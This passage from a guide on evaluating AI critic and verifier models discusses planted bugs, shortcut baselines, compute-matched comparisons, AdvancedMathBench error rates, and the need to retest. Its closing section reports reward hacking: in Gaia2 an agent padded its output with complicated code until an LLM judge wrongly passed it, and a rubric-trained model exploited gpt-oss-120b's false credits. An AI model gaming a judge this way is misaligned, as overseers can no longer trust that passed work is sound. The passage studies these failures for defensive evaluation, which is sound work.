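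Planted errors differ somewhat from natural ones. The bugs inserted for CriticGPT were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than bugs that reviewers had found in ChatGPT's code. A good test therefore includes some of the generator's past mistakes. It can also include harmless changes, such as a renamed variable, to see if the critic objects to them. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its automatic checker with changes known to keep a solution valid and changes known to break it.

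Keeping a correct and a faulty version of the same function also prevents the critic from succeeding by a shortcut. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found such a shortcut in a large set of human-graded proofs. They wrote a rule that called a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle". Otherwise, the rule called the proof right if the proof contained a line of three hyphens, and wrong if it didn't. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, because models were bad at geometry and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens.

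Mahdavi and colleagues also show why one test set isn't enough. They rewarded a Qwen model for right verdicts on proofs, which raised the share of its approvals that were right from 23% to 54% on a separate set of competition proofs. They then tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions had the right answer. It approved only 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67% before training, while the share of its approvals that were right hardly changed, from 60% to 63%. These figures imply that the trained critic rejected about 83% of the solutions with right answers and 90% of those with wrong ones. Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, but the critic still seems to have become stricter without getting much better at telling right from wrong.

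### What to compare the critic with

The simplest way to test a critic is to compare the generator's scores with and without it. Xi and colleagues' generator, based on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 63.4% on AQuA without a critic and 59.5% with one trained only by imitating example critiques. The same kind of critic raised the generator's scores on two other maths test sets, so an average over all three would have hidden the drop.

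A fair test also compares the generator-critic pair with the generator alone, using the same amount of computing. One round of draft, critique and revision takes three model calls. The generator could use those calls to write three independent drafts, and the team could choose among them by a vote or by running its tests. Xi and colleagues made this comparison with their best critic and found that a vote among revised answers beat a vote among three times as many single drafts.

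The number of calls is only a rough measure of computing, however. During RefCritic's training, the average critique grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for one model and from 3,000 to 8,000 for another. A critique that long can use more tokens than several drafts, so it is better to match total tokens or total spending.

A third comparison is with a generator told only to check its work again. If it does as well as the full loop, the improvement comes from the second look, and the team doesn't need to sort true objections from false ones.

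### AdvancedMathBench as a worked case

The half of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests critics has 888 proofs written by models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. Mathematicians with doctoral training marked the errors in each. These are some of the results, with a last column that applies the precision formula to a generator whose proofs are 90% correct:

| Critic | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count | Precision if 90% are valid |
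|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 54% |

If the benchmark had contained only flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 would have ranked first among these critics and Claude Opus 4.8 last, but a critic that rejected every proof would have scored higher than all of them. On the valid proofs, GPT-5.5 raised about six times as many false objections as Claude.

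Claude missed more than six in ten of the flawed proofs, so that doesn't make it the better critic. The precision column is only an illustration, because the researchers deliberately kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Both the valid and the flawed proofs are therefore harder to judge than usual.

In one analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It objected to omitted routine steps, equivalent ways of stating something, or notation that made no difference. A team could try to reduce these false rejections with clearer instructions about what a proof may omit.

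Being good at writing proofs didn't make a model a better critic overall. Across 11 models, the ones that wrote better proofs also rejected more flawed ones (a correlation of 0.78), but they tended to reject more valid ones too. Proof-writing ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with the combined score, which requires a critic to do well at both rejecting flawed proofs and accepting valid ones.

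The model that scores the reasons against the experts' notes, gpt-oss-120b, counts an objection as a false positive, meaning a false objection, if any of these is true:

- The critic objects to a step that the experts did not mark as wrong.
- The step is wrong, but the critic's reason doesn't match theirs.
- The proof's text doesn't support the objection.

(Elsewhere, the same paper uses "false positive" for a flawed proof that the critic accepts, which is a missed error.)

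One proof in the benchmark is meant to show that, of all curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Its fatal mistake, in step 9, is that it shows that only a circle could be the shortest curve but never shows that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 also contains a harmless sign error. A critic scores 1 if it finds both errors and invents none, 0.75 if it finds only the fatal error, 0.5 if it mentions only the sign error, and 0 if it approves the proof.

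The scale is more lenient toward false objections than it may appear. If a critic rejects this proof solely because of an invented division by zero in step 3, the rules appear to give it 0.5, because its overall verdict is right. In a test, that score at least separates this critic from one with sound reasons. But the researchers also used the scale as a training reward, where the critic would still get partial reward for an entirely false objection.

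As in the code-review benchmarks, an objection to a real error counts as false if the experts missed that error. The benchmark limits this problem by having experts mark every error up to the first fatal one instead of stopping at the first error. Objections to later steps don't count as false just because the experts left those steps unmarked.

Small mistakes pose a similar difficulty. The scoring instructions count a proof as correct only if it has no errors, including ones that a small edit would fix. A critic that approves a sound proof with a slip in the notation therefore scores 0, though many readers would not want it to object. Anyone who uses this scheme in a pipeline should decide in advance whether the critic should reject work for such slips.

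### When either model changes

Earlier results showed that a critic's error rates depend on its prompt and its generator, so the team should repeat the test whenever the critic, its prompt or its generator changes. Mahdavi and colleagues tested one Qwen model with two prompts for judging proofs. With a general prompt, it approved nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of its approvals were right. With a stricter one, it approved 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of its approvals were right.

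Retesting is especially important if the generator learns from the critic's verdicts, because it may learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. In one experiment in *Gaia2*, an agent in training learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code until the judge, a language model, wrongly passed the work. The researchers fixed this by adding a check on the style of the output.

A better critic reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy gpt-oss-120b, which checked the model's medical and science answers against lists of criteria. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with a panel of reference judges 92% of the time. During training, the panel found that 15–28% of the criteria gpt-oss-120b newly credited as met had not been met. The critic's overall accuracy overstated its reliability on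 the judgments that the generator was learning from.

The team should keep its original test set so that it can compare a new critic with the old one. For a new generator, it also needs fresh samples, because the original set contains the old generator's mistakes and the new generator may make subtler ones.

The team has to redo the break-even calculation for a better generator, even if the critic's rates stay the same. In the invented example, cutting the share of faulty functions from 5% to 2% would reduce repairs from about 22 to 9 per 1,000 functions, while breakages would hardly change.
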